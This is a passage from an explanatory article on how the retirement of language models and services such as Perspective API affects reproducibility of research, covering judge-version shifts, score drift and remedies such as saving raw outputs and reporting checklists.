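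The reply works less well when the new test disagrees with the old one. One study that Angermeir and colleagues reran had proposed a way to improve summaries of code. They had to use a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with it the method still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP worse. The method may never have worked for those languages, or it may have worked only with the earlier version. Testing more models would show how well the method works now, but not which explanation is right.

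Other models are no help in checking a claim about the retired model itself. If a paper reports that a particular chatbot gave unsafe medical advice in 2025, the good behaviour of the chatbot's successor is not evidence against that claim. Other models are also no help with questions about a single past decision, such as whether a retired screening model would have kept a trial if the trial's abstract had been worded differently.

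Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, compared different models' answers to 50 approve-or-decline cases. The hosting company Groq recommended GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B, but the two gave opposite decisions in 19 cases, or 38%. The models ran with different settings, and the researchers chose this comparison after collecting the answers, so the exact percentage means little. Still, it would be unwise to use a recommended successor to work out what the old model would have decided.

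Agreement between models can mislead. If several were trained on the same retracted paper, they may all repeat its claim. To check the claim, a researcher then needs evidence from outside the models, such as a new experiment or a person's reading of the sources.

### When the retired model was the judge

The loss is most serious when researchers used the retired model to measure their results. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, and users who need to move to another tool will get no direct help.

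Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. Some language models were trained on text filtered with Perspective and then scored for safety with Perspective too. If Perspective wrongly rated a harmless phrase as toxic, a model would have scored better by avoiding it.

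The scores had changed long before the closure. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) describes how unannounced updates made comparisons between older and newer studies unfair. When Pozzobon's team rescored a standard set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A model tested in 2023 could have looked safer than one tested in 2021 only because the tool had started giving lower toxicity scores.

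The service also had faults that rescoring could not fix. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, reports that it wrongly scores German text as more toxic. A study that compared online discussions in different countries might therefore have concluded that Germans were ruder. To check such a conclusion, researchers need people to label some of the original comments. They can still do this after the closure if they kept the text.

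#### Can another judge take over?

If a language model used as a judge is replaced, a published claim such as "this model passes 80% of the tests" may no longer hold, even if the ranking of the tested models does. In *ARE-bench* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on 93% of 9,874 items, and changing the judge left the ranking almost unchanged. But most items were easy passes, and of the 1,764 items that one judge marked as failed, the other passed 37%. *Omni-Persona* (2026) also reports that a new judge changed the models' scores more than their order.

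Sometimes the order changes as well. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three language models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three ways in which a new judge can go wrong, each with a different remedy:

- The new judge is stricter or more lenient but keeps the proposals in roughly the same order. Researchers can adjust the scores. The newer Qwen model mostly fitted this pattern, with scores about a third of a standard deviation higher.
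- The new judge puts the proposals in a different order. No adjustment can fix this, so researchers have to score everything again.
- The new judge barely distinguishes between proposals. Researchers should not use it for this task. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected top group changed.

Newer versions were not reliably better judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from four other datasets, where only one of the tested upgrades clearly improved the judge's accuracy.

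Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to find out which problem a new judge has. It compares the new judge's scores with the old one's, so researchers need to run it, or at least save enough of the old scores, before the old judge becomes unavailable. Hartmann and colleagues saved scores on a much larger scale for Perspective, publishing them for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can score the same texts with a new tool and compare the results. They can't use the archive to score a new text, and the archive can't show which tool is right. For that they need human judgements, and Perspective's scores sometimes agreed poorly with those.

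### What each remedy preserves

No single measure preserves everything that a later researcher might need.

| Remedy | What it makes possible later | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version in the paper | Finding the papers that a known fault affects | Any way to run the model after shutdown |
| Saved prompts and settings | Trying the same procedure on another model | The original answers |
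| Saved raw outputs | Checking the analysis and reanalysing the results | Answers to new questions |
| A copy of open weights | Putting new questions to the same model | Usually the training data; suitable hardware and software |
| Weights archived by the provider | Restoring the model, if the provider agrees | Any right for outsiders to use it |
| Continued access for researchers | Putting new questions to the old model while access lasts | A guarantee that access will continue and nothing around the model will change |

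Saving raw outputs probably helps most for the least effort. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight models extracted the structure of a prompt. The hosting company withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, most of the analysis could still be checked, and much of it did not hold up. For example, the data clearly showed which model was worst, but not which was best. Sarkar notes that half of the paper's claims would have been untestable with only the summary tables.

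Sarkar could not resolve every question from the outputs. Sarkar had originally reported that models from two companies were inaccessible, then found that the test software timed out if an answer took longer than 60 seconds. The timeout was the most likely explanation, but Sarkar could not confirm it because the models were no longer available, and so withdrew the finding. Some of the withdrawn models have open weights, so a researcher with suitable hardware could still run them, but on different software that might not reproduce the original delay.

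Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require papers to report the exact model version, just as clinical studies report the lot number of a drug. For work that others will need to repeat for many years, they recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper. This is good advice for a study that can use any capable model, but it doesn't help a researcher who is studying a closed model.

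Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that authors complete for each model they use. For every model, it asks for the exact version, its role in the study, the access date, the prompts, the settings, and the number of runs with the variation between them. For a hosted model, authors also give:

- the platform and type of access
- whether the provider still serves the version, and any announced retirement date
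- a plan for repeating the work after retirement
- the amount of use and its cost

Authors who run a model themselves describe the hardware and the exact software environment. According to Dong and colleagues, none of the four major reporting standards they compared covers retirement dates or plans.

Under the checklist, later researchers have only what authors choose to save. The retirement plan can be a set of released outputs, a named open-weight substitute with its own results, or a statement that exact repetition will be impossible. The last option is honest but leaves later researchers with nothing to examine. A journal could reasonably require raw outputs unless privacy or copyright prevents their release. Dong and colleagues warn reviewers not to reject papers because of their checklist answers, since researchers with small budgets may have little choice of model.

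Ku and Siddiqui point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and the logs under their control for at least six months. It does not require them to keep the model itself available, and most research tools are not high-risk. For most studies, researchers therefore have to save the evidence themselves while the model is still running.
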